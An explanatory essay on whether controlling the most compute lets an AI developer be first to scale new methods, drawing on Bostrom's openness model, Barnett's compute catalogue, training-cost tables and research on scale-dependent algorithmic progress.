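# Who would first use a new AI method at scale, and whether controlling the most compute gives a decisive advantage

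## The question, where it came from and the quantities involved

AI developers can get more capable systems by using more computing power (compute) or by finding a better way to use it. A new method here means any change in how a developer builds or runs a model (its architecture, training procedure or data) that gives more capability for the same compute. A method's full value becomes clear only when someone runs it on very large hardware, which few organisations own or can rent. Forecasters and philosophers have argued since at least 2010 about who is likely to do this first and how much they would gain over everyone else. The most extreme outcome they debate is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including states.

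### Inventing, scaling and profiting

People discussing who "wins" with a new method tend to conflate three roles. The inventor has the idea and shows that it works, usually at a small scale. The first to scale is the developer that first uses the method in a training run or deployment near the largest size of its time. The beneficiary makes money or gains power from the method, and may be neither the inventor nor the first to scale.

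Researchers can invent a new AI method without an unusual amount of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, came from researchers who had about as much data and compute as others before them. Running such a design near the limit of the world's hardware takes far more compute.

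In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a mining company that devises a way to reach previously inaccessible ore. The company can profit even if every other mining company copies the technique, because it owns ore. Economists call the ore a complementary asset, meaning something that gains value from the new idea. In AI the obvious complementary asset is hardware, and its owner can gain from methods that other people invented and published. Bostrom adds that copying takes time and effort, so an inventor who hides nothing still gets a head start.

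Even the company that runs a model may not be the one that profits from it. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. When those companies sell access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic books the revenue and pays them a share, reportedly $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue that year. Microsoft, by contrast, used to pay OpenAI 20% of the revenue from OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received nothing from those sales.

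### Compute as a total and as a rate

"Compute" can mean either a total or a rate. The total is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a piece of work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts a model's training compute as all the FLOP in its first long training phase plus those in later fine-tuning. The rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), describes hardware. A US executive order of October 2023 used both measures, setting reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

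Money and time link the two. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real job achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. It needs about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. A developer with 100,000 such chips finishes in 47 days. A developer with 10,000 pays the same bill and waits more than 15 months, by which time the method may no longer be new. For the question of who goes first, then, the rate can matter as much as the budget. (Epoch AI compares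 whole fleets in "H100-equivalents", using the chip's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, about double the 16-bit figure.)

Compute also differs from algorithms, data and trained models, which are easy to copy. While one company is using a chip, nobody else can, and the chip's owner can deny others access. Sastry and colleagues based their case for regulating AI through its hardware on this difference. It is also why the owner of the most chips might still have an advantage after a method is published.

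### Experiments, final training and serving users

Developers spend compute on trying out ideas, on the final training run that produces a released model, and on serving users (inference). The final run gets most of the public attention but accounts for a small part of the spending. Denain and Wu estimate that it took 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax (which spent $141 million) and 12.3% at Z.ai ($216 million), two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public.

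Besides experiments in the strict sense, the rest includes making synthetic training data, training models that are never released, and doing the trial runs, often called ["derisking runs"](Epoch AI), that precede a large training run.

These are also shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of operations is probably somewhat lower.

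The share of compute that goes to serving users is harder to determine. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most of the world's AI compute went to inference, which is plausible for an industry that includes web search and speech recognition. The share appears to be lower at the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to an estimate reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A developer that controls its chips can also move them from one use to another, though Epoch AI notes that this may not hold for chips on which a cloud partner hosts the developer's models.

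"Frontier" is also ambiguous. People use it for both the most capable models and the largest training runs, but the most capable model doesn't always come from the largest run. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its GPT-4.5. Epoch AI notes that the company had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation. "Compute-rich" is a safer term for a developer with one of the largest compute budgets, whatever its models can do, and "compute-poor" for one with roughly a tenth of that budget or less.

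### A world short of ideas

The question of who gains from a late breakthrough goes back to an October 2010 conference talk in Munich, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010). It discussed an argument that several well-known AI forecasters had made. They expected hardware equivalent to the human brain to become cheap within a few decades, and software of human-level ability to follow within two decades of that. They concluded that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually attacked the second step, arguing that people could have fast chips without knowing how to write the software.

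Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the talk, Sandberg (2010) observed that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had made no comparable leap. He suspected that progress was slow because it depends on ideas that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand working for ten, because each experiment takes time and the next has to wait for its result.

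If hardware is the limit, somebody will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest available machine can barely run it. Little hardware will be left for more copies, and any intelligence explosion (AI improving AI, with each gain speeding the next) can go no faster than the supply of chips allows. If ideas are the limit, hardware will keep improving until somebody finds the missing idea, and they can then run many copies at once, or faster and bigger ones. Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would come either early and gradually or late and abruptly, and that an abrupt arrival would bring strong first-mover advantages.

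The spare capacity in the late case is a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines this as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Some invented numbers show the difference. If the world has 20 million chips and a system needs two million, ten copies can run, and only a very large organization can run even one. If a system needs a thousand chips, 20,000 copies can run, and a modest company could rent enough chips to start.

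The evidence from 2010 is out of date in one respect. Sandberg found only a weak link between hardware and AI performance in many domains, but the performance of today's large models improves predictably with compute, as Sastry and colleagues stress. Developers now buy chips to use immediately, so hardware isn't sitting unused until someone finds a better method. There could still be an overhang relative to a future method that needs much less compute. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI compute at around 20 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI used 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together did not use most of it. Someone could switch a lot of hardware to a new purpose, but they would have to outbid its current users.

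### Bostrom on scarce ideas and scarce hardware

Bostrom started from a different question. OpenAI had recently launched with a promise of openness, and he asked whether sharing source code and research would be good for the world in the long run. His answer, first released as a technical report in 2016, deals in part with who ends up in control.

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data. More of them will work near the state of the art, so the race will be closer, and Bostrom worries that the leader may then be unable to pause for safety work. Influence will depend on who has the hardware. Its distribution roughly matches that of existing wealth and power, since money buys it, many countries have some, and governments can partly control it.

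This changes if the inventors keep the method secret. Bostrom describes breakthroughs in algorithms as "more lumpy, stochastic, and local" than computing power. A single company or a few people might find the one insight that makes AI dramatically more general and efficient. Bostrom thinks this is more likely than their gaining a similar advantage by cornering most of the world's compute. OpenAI's share of the world's compute at the end of 2025 is consistent with that judgement so far. But if a secret method needs a giant cluster, its inventors must own one or find a partner that does.

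So far openness seems to favour those who already have resources, but Bostrom gives a reason why it might do the reverse. Under complete secrecy, each group must make every necessary discovery itself, which gives large groups an advantage out of proportion to their size. Under openness, discoveries are shared, and the winner may be whoever adds the last one. A small group has a reasonable chance of making a single discovery. If there is also a hardware overhang, and that last discovery sets off an intelligence explosion, openness raises the chance that a small group gains control of the future.

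This step assumes, though Bostrom does not say so, that the small group either stops publishing at the decisive moment or gains so much in the first weeks that others copy it too late. If the group kept publishing to the end, everyone with hardware could use the last idea too. The group might plausibly stop publishing, since Bostrom discusses projects that start open and close later. Overall, he concludes that openness could raise or lower the influence of established powers, depending on whether hardware or software is the bottleneck.

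### The toy model

In a note, Bostrom backs the claim about group size with a small model, which he calls too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes k key ideas. Each idea arrives independently, at a rate r per researcher-year. A lone researcher who works for y years therefore has each idea with probability

p = 1 − e^(−r·y)

and has all k of them with probability p^k. A group of n people who share everything has each idea with probability q = 1 − e^(−r·n·y), and all of them with probability q^k. The group's chance of success is thus (q/p)^k times the individual's.

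If r is 0.1, a researcher working alone waits ten years on average for a given idea. Over one year, p is then 0.095 for one person and q is 0.632 for a group of ten.

| Ideas needed (k) | One person succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | about 290 |

Ten people are somewhat less than ten times as likely as one person to find a single missing idea within a year, but about 290 times as likely to find all three if three are missing. Over ten years, the ratio for three ideas drops to about 4, because even one person working alone has had time to find most of them.

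Openness would shift the advantage from the group of ten to a hundred people who each work alone. If everyone must find three ideas in secret, the chance that at least one of the hundred succeeds within the year is about 8%, compared with 25% for the group. If two of the three ideas are published, everyone is looking for the same last one and each researcher is equally likely to find it first, so the odds are ten to one that one of the hundred will.

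The model treats ten people working for one year as exactly equivalent to one person working for ten years, which Sandberg denied. If ideas must come in sequence, extra researchers help less and the large group's advantage shrinks. The model also assumes equal talent, perfect sharing inside the group and no leaks out of it.

The model's most serious omission is the compute needed to find out whether an idea works. It assumes that a researcher who has the right idea knows it immediately, without testing it. Real developers have many plausible ideas, and checking whether one still helps at large scale often takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives this as the reason experiments take up most of the leading labs' compute spending. Suppose the lone researcher has enough compute to test only one idea in ten. The effective rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the group's advantage with a single idea missing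 rises from 6.6 to about 64, so hardware matters even in the case where ideas were supposed to be the only scarce thing.

However, Epoch AI also points out that a shortage of compute pushes smaller labs towards risky ideas that could greatly reduce the compute they need, while a leading lab may stick to proven recipes because a failed giant run is so expensive. A follower can also skip many experiments if it learns from the leader what works. If so, followers should use a larger share of their research compute on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that MiniMax fits it and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to show much.

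Bostrom's model also ends at the discovery of a new method, but most of the competition over the method comes later. A developer has to test it at increasing scale and then commit a large share of its hardware to it. Rivals notice, and copy it or find their own version. If the method makes AI better at AI research, whoever has it may find the next one sooner. Whether a lead grows or fades then depends on how large that gain is compared with how fast rivals copy. The importance of compute could vary greatly between these steps.

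## What it takes to test a new method

Developers test new methods in stages because trying every idea on the largest hardware would be too expensive. The owner of that hardware gets to test first only if the early stages also require it.

### From an idea to a full-scale run

Coming up with a new method takes researchers' time but almost no compute. To test it, they usually start with two small training runs, one with the old method and one with the new, using the same data and number of operations. They then compare how well the two models predict text that neither has seen. These tests use little compute, but their results can easily be misleading. The difference may be no larger than the chance variation between two runs of the same method, or the new method may do better only because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the old one.

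If the gain looks real, the researchers repeat the comparison at larger sizes. At each size they work out the compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. This gain can shrink along the way. Suppose it is 2 at 10^21 FLOP and falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. By 10^24 FLOP almost nothing is left of it, and at 10^25 the new method is worse than the old. (Some methods do the opposite and gain more at larger sizes, so a small test makes them look worse than they are.)

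A method can also fail for engineering reasons. It may need fewer operations but take longer, because chips sit idle while waiting for data from one another. Researchers may notice this only when they run the method on many chips, although a few training steps can be enough to reveal it.

The developer then starts the full-scale run, which is larger than any it has tried with the method. Training can become unstable at a size nobody has tested, or the finished model can be worse than the developer predicted from the smaller runs. The run also ties up a lot of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 occupied between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

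The table below gives rough costs for runs of different sizes, assuming H100 chips that reach 25% of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour.

| Size of run | Rental cost | On 8 chips | On 1,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | $2,250 | 6 days | 1 hour | – |
| 10^22 FLOP | $22,500 | 2 months | 11 hours | – |
| 10^23 FLOP | $225,000 | 19 months | 5 days | – |
| 10^24 FLOP | $2.25 million | 16 years | 47 days | 11 hours |
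| 10^25 FLOP | $22.5 million | 160 years | 15 months | 5 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | $225 million | 1,600 years | 13 years | 47 days |

The dashes are there because nobody would spread a small model over 100,000 chips. Someone with that many chips would run many small tests at once instead.

A university group with eight chips can finish a test of 10^21 FLOP within a week. A company with 1,000 chips can reach 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the largest run in the table, in less than two months. For larger tests, a developer needs tens of thousands of chips to get an answer while the method is still new. Large hardware also speeds up research in which each big test depends on the result of the last one, because it can cut the wait for a result from 15 months to five days.

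The cost of a research programme depends heavily on how early it rules out bad ideas. A developer might test 1,000 ideas at 10^21 FLOP each, then test the survivors at ten times the compute, and so on up to 10^25 FLOP. If nine in ten fail at every stage, each stage costs $2.25 million and all five cost about $11 million, or 5% of a full-scale run. If only half fail at every stage, 62 ideas reach the last one and the total is about $1.8 billion, enough for nearly eight full-scale runs. So a developer with little compute can do well as long as small tests predict the results of large ones. When they don't, the developer with the most hardware has a big advantage, because it can test many doubtful ideas at a scale large enough to show whether they work.

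### What 36 published methods cost

The best data on how much compute tests have used come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wanted to know whether governments could slow the improvement of AI methods by capping compute. He studied the developers' accounts of two leading open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and of the earlier models they built on. From these he listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the first long phase in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the operations for every model the researchers trained and to estimate the combined speed of the chips they used.

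The Transformer, which both models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would now cost about $90 at the prices in the table. Its inventors did all their experiments on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the peak speed of a single H100.

Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations. So would a cap on total operations set at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. He concluded that caps alone would probably not slow progress much, and that US export controls on chips probably don't stop rival countries from developing new methods. This suggests that many important methods could be tested without the largest hardware, so having it gave no one a head start in testing them.

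That was truer of 2017 than of 2024. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible number of operations, the number used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold a year. By Barnett's figures, a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much speed each year, so the cost of a typical published test nearly doubled annually.

His catalogue has eight entries from 2024, and seven of them used at least 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 1,600 times as much as the Transformer. The highest figure, 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, was for multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming pieces of text at once instead of only the next one. Its tests would cost about $870,000 at the table's prices and take six years on eight H100s.

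Thirteen of the 36 entries also have no estimate of chip speed, including nine of the 11 that used the most operations. The half that fits on eight H100s is therefore half of the entries with an estimate, which exclude most of the biggest tests.

If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects the median hardware for an innovation to be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and the median test that uses a significant amount of compute to take 10^24 FLOP. According to the table, that much compute would cost a little over $2 million, which a modest company could afford but most university groups could not. Developers used 10 to 100 times more than 10^24 FLOP for the largest training runs of 2025.

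### Methods that need many chips for a short time

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations to test. Most of these made training large models more efficient while producing mathematically identical results, so researchers didn't need to train a whole model to check its quality. But they did need many chips to see whether the method ran faster. The test of PTD-P, a 2021 technique that divides one training run across many chips in three ways at once, used hardware with a combined speed equal to about 485 H100s, the most in the catalogue.

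Owning a large cluster gives a group first access to tests of this kind. It probably also affects who thinks of such methods, since a group with eight chips has little reason to work on problems that arise with a thousand. But 485 H100s is only about 1% of the low estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster. Tests in this part of the field have needed clusters that are large by academic standards but far smaller than the world's biggest.

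Barnett's list also gives a rough idea of how much computation it takes to test another group's published method. DeepSeek used two methods that other groups had introduced, and ran its own tests of both. Its tests of fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply missing text between a given beginning and end, took about a third more operations than the original tests. Its tests of multi-token prediction, which it adapted, took a bit less than half as many as the originals. Two cases can't establish a rule, but in neither did publication come close to eliminating the computation needed for testing.

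Later papers can also test an idea at a larger scale. The catalogue's 2022 paper on training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, used 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A 2023 paper by a different group used about 20 times as much.

### What the papers leave out

Barnett's estimates understate the compute researchers used, since papers mostly leave out failed experiments and early attempts. But they may overstate how much researchers needed, because the leading companies had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Barnett expects that under a cap, these companies would have run smaller tests and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

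Other gaps mostly lead to underestimates of the compute that testing takes. Barnett counted the first paper on each method, but the evidence that a method keeps working at large scale often comes later and takes more compute. He also had to rely on open models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret. Those secret methods may have needed much more hardware to develop.

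The catalogue leaves out post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a useful product, which has produced some of the largest recent gains. There is a little evidence on how much compute it takes. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending for 2024, it assumed that training the company's first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the models they started from. For one built on GPT-4o, that could mean 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even the top of this wide assumed range is well below the largest pretraining runs, which suggests that a very important method can reach its first major release without a record-size run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI later made GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

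But the number of operations is a poor guide to cost here. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and is trained to favour the successful ones. Denain and Wu assume that this uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining does, because the model spends so much of the time generating text. The same number of operations can therefore cost several times as much as in pretraining.

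Even though new methods could be tested with little compute, companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and universities produced the other seven. Epoch AI similarly observes that modern language models, the scaling laws that predict their performance, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, though it concedes that inventing them may not have required much compute. Large companies also pay more and attract many of the best researchers, so their record isn't good evidence that they succeeded because of their hardware.

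### How much developers spend on experiments

The most expensive set of tests in Barnett's catalogue would cost less than a million dollars at the table's prices, but leading developers spend billions of dollars on research compute outside their final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took less than a quarter of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI).

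The estimates are uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that final runs are a minority of the spending. OpenAI's total comes from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $1 billion for research compute as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI guessed that this meant two. The final runs' share is 9.6% under that guess, but it would be 12% if the cost covered one year and 8% if it covered three.

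MiniMax's share, the highest of the three at 22.6%, depends a lot on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only place its training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models from the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, close to the other two. This is a lower bound, because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo. MiniMax may therefore not be much of an exception.

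More recent figures are much larger. Anthropic spent about $6 billion on compute for research and training in the first half of 2026, based on the compute bill Downing reported from its stock-market filing, minus the cost of serving customers. That is nearly one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. If final training runs took the same share as at the other three companies, roughly $5 billion went to other research and training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

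Part of this money pays for things other than testing methods, such as making synthetic data. The price of a single test doesn't easily explain the rest. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research other than final training runs, enough to repeat the most expensive set of tests in Barnett's catalogue more than 5,000 times. Most of the money presumably goes to ideas that fail and to larger tests of the ideas that pass, alone and in combination. AI agents that can run experiments on their own would add to the number of experiments waiting to be run.

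Compute-poor developers can afford many small tests but fall behind on large ones. Excluding its final runs, MiniMax had about $110 million of research compute for the year. At the table's prices, that would buy around 480 tests of 10^23 FLOP, 48 of 10^24, or five of 10^25, but only half of one test of 10^26. OpenAI's $4.5 billion would buy 200 tests of 10^25 FLOP or 20 of 10^26.

So MiniMax could have tested almost any one idea up to 10^24 FLOP, and a few beyond that. OpenAI could test far more ideas and take many of them nearly to full scale. Only the last step or two requires the largest hardware. Before that, its owner can make more attempts and finish the larger ones sooner.

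MiniMax and Zhipu spend heavily on experiments, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that smaller companies can't avoid most of this cost by copying methods the leaders have already tested. DeepSeek's repeat tests of published methods also suggest this. But MiniMax and Zhipu's spending would look the same if they were mostly pursuing their own ideas, and their accounts don't separate spending on those ideas from spending on copied methods.

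### What a large test displaces

When all of a developer's chips are in use, running a big test means giving up other work those chips would have done. The value of that work, which economists call the opportunity cost, makes the test more expensive than the chips' rental price suggests.

Anthropic's filing shows how quickly revenue can rise relative to compute spending. The company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in that later quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute.

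Most of that compute wasn't used to serve customers, so revenue per dollar of compute that did serve them was even higher than these ratios suggest. First-half revenue was $16.3 billion, and serving customers took less than $3 billion of compute, so each dollar of compute spent on serving brought in at least $5.50. At this rate, the chips for a $225 million training run could have supported more than $1.2 billion in sales.

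That estimate is probably too high for most real decisions. It assumes that paying customers are waiting for capacity and that the next customer would bring in as much revenue as the average one. Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that run on its cloud partners' chips, and as Epoch AI notes, a developer may be unable to use those chips for research. Still, a developer with a lot of compute and a popular product gives up more by running a large test than a developer with few customers does.

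A developer that needs more chips can rent them, as Anthropic does. According to Forlini, its deals with Elon Musk's SpaceX alone cover up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. But the filing calls the market for compute "intensely competitive" and warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply Anthropic and compete with it, could put their own needs first. A developer that owns its chips avoids this risk, but by using them it gives up the rent they could earn. SpaceX, for example, rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

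Research already takes most of the compute at a company like Anthropic, so a large test will often displace other research rather than customer use. One run at 10^25 FLOP uses as many operations as 100 tests at 10^23 or 10,000 at 10^21. To justify the large run, a research manager has to believe it will be more useful than all the smaller tests it would replace, and when a method is new, it usually won't be.

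As Epoch AI argues, a frontier developer has much more money to lose than a smaller one when a risky method fails. GPT-4.5's final run would have cost between about $170 million and $790 million at $2 per chip-hour, while all of MiniMax's final runs for a year cost about $32 million. A failure would also have wasted months of OpenAI's time on one of the largest clusters in the world.

A trial at 10^25 FLOP would have taken 16% of MiniMax's research compute for the year, but less than half a percent of OpenAI's. A developer with a lot of compute can therefore run an intermediate test to catch a failure before the full-scale run, while one with little may have to skip that test and risk its final model on the method. If the method works and the smaller developer publishes it, the finished model also serves as a large test for everyone else. A rival with ten times the hardware can then start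 its own full-scale run at much less risk.

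## Methods that gain more on larger hardware

A rival with ten times the hardware may also gain more from a published method than the developer that first showed it worked, because the compute-equivalent gain of some methods rises with the size of the run.

### The gain as a function of compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) expresses the gain from a new method as a function, f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to perform as well as the old method does with C FLOP. If f(C) is always 3, the new method needs a third of the compute at every scale, and one small test is enough to measure the gain. If f(C) rises with C, the method is scale-dependent, and a gain measured at one scale does not hold at any other.

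Take an invented method with

f(C) = (C/C₀)^0.2, where C₀ = 10^20 FLOP

C is the compute that the old method would need, so working out what a developer gains from a given budget B takes one more step. Setting B equal to C/f(C) and solving for C gives

C = C₀ × (B/C₀)^1.25

and the developer's gain is C/B.

| Developer's budget (B) | Old method would need (C) | Gain (C/B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^17 | 0.32 |
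| 10^20 FLOP | 10^20 | 1 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^22 | 3.2 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 | 10 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^27 | 32 |

A developer with 10^24 FLOP has 100 times as much compute as one with 10^22. If both adopt the method, both benefit, but the larger developer's lead grows to what it would be if it had 316 times as much compute and both still used the old method. If f(C) were constant, the lead would stay at 100-fold. Anyone who tries the method at 10^18 FLOP will think it isn't worth using.

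### Two changes that account for most of the measured progress

In 2024, Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given quality fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, wanted to explain this estimate because it wasn't clear which inventions could have saved that much compute.

The MIT group began with ablations, replacing individual components of a small Transformer with older versions and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss (its error in predicting text). Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate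 gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after including other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested themselves, Gundlach and colleagues reached a total of only about 76, which left a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

They then looked for it in the slopes. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. To the best results at each level of compute they fitted

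loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for a Transformer with older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. So the refinements made since 2017 hardly changed α, but switching from the LSTM to the Transformer raised it a lot. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

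By these exponents, if one developer has r times as much compute as another, switching both from LSTMs to Transformers makes the gap equivalent to r^(0.093/0.067), or r^1.39, in LSTM compute. A tenfold gap becomes equivalent to a 24-fold one, and a 100-fold gap to one of nearly 600-fold. The models themselves differ less. A developer with a hundredth of its rival's compute would have a removable loss (the part above 1.9) 36% higher than its rival's if both used LSTMs, and 53% higher if both used Transformers.

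The other scale-dependent change corrected earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model learns from, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute for a bigger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally.

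Gundlach and colleagues trained nothing for this part. They took DeepMind's formula as the truth,

loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

and calculated what a developer would lose by following the older advice. At 10^20 FLOP, that advice makes the model about twice as large as it should be, and correcting it is worth a factor of only 1.2. At 10^24 FLOP, it leads to a model with 1.2 trillion parameters where the formula recommends about 41 billion, and the correction is worth a factor of 18. This tells us what the advice would have cost anyone who followed it. Gundlach and colleagues note that nobody knows how many developers did.

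The paper then estimates the total gain at a training scale of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it takes as typical of notable models in 2023, though the largest runs were much bigger. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which attributes 88% of the gain to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two changes that depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, all of these inventions together would have given a gain of only about 20, which is less than the paper's estimate of how much hardware improved in a decade.

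A scale-dependent method also continues to bring its owner new gains after invention stops. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical world that switches to Transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its training runs. If the advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger by 2025, standard measurements will show seven years of algorithmic progress, even though nobody has invented anything since the switch. Those extra gains go to whoever can afford the larger runs.

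### How far to trust the extrapolation

The figure of 3,360 is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led the 2024 estimate, notes that the experiments ended at about 10^18 FLOP, or 10^17 for LSTMs. Reaching the 2023 figure requires assuming that the fitted power laws hold for another four or five orders of magnitude.

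Over that distance, small errors in the slopes produce very large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller and then 25% larger, keeping the loss they had measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their ICML 2026 abstract gave 6,930 for the same years, twice the current figure. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain under all these assumptions, so the breakdown of the gain is more reliable than the total.

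The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the MIT group found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. With better settings, the LSTM might have scaled better.

Results from larger runs also suggest that the gain grows with scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses training compute figures from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, which compared it with earlier translation systems. The smaller Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP as an older system with 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold gain. The larger one used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP against 1.2 × 10^21, a 52-fold gain. That increase is close to what the exponents from the tiny models would predict. It may be partly luck, since there are only two points and at least one of the older systems was an ensemble, which combines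 several models and uses a lot of compute to get a good result.

The share of progress that depends on scale could be larger than 88%. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which run only a few of a model's many sub-networks on each token, as a constant 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers in which this gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimates it at 7 for 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20 for 10^20 FLOP. Researchers are still finding methods that gain more at larger scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a better scaling exponent from growing a large model out of a smaller one instead of training it from scratch.

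### Methods that help small runs more

The gain from a new method can also shrink as compute grows, which favours developers with less compute. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses experiments by Wen and colleagues on optimizers, the rules by which training adjusts a model's parameters. One optimizer's advantage over another shrank as the models grew, and the paper suggests that it may eventually disappear. Filtering low-quality text out of the training data may be similar. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helped at small compute budgets but hurt at large enough ones.

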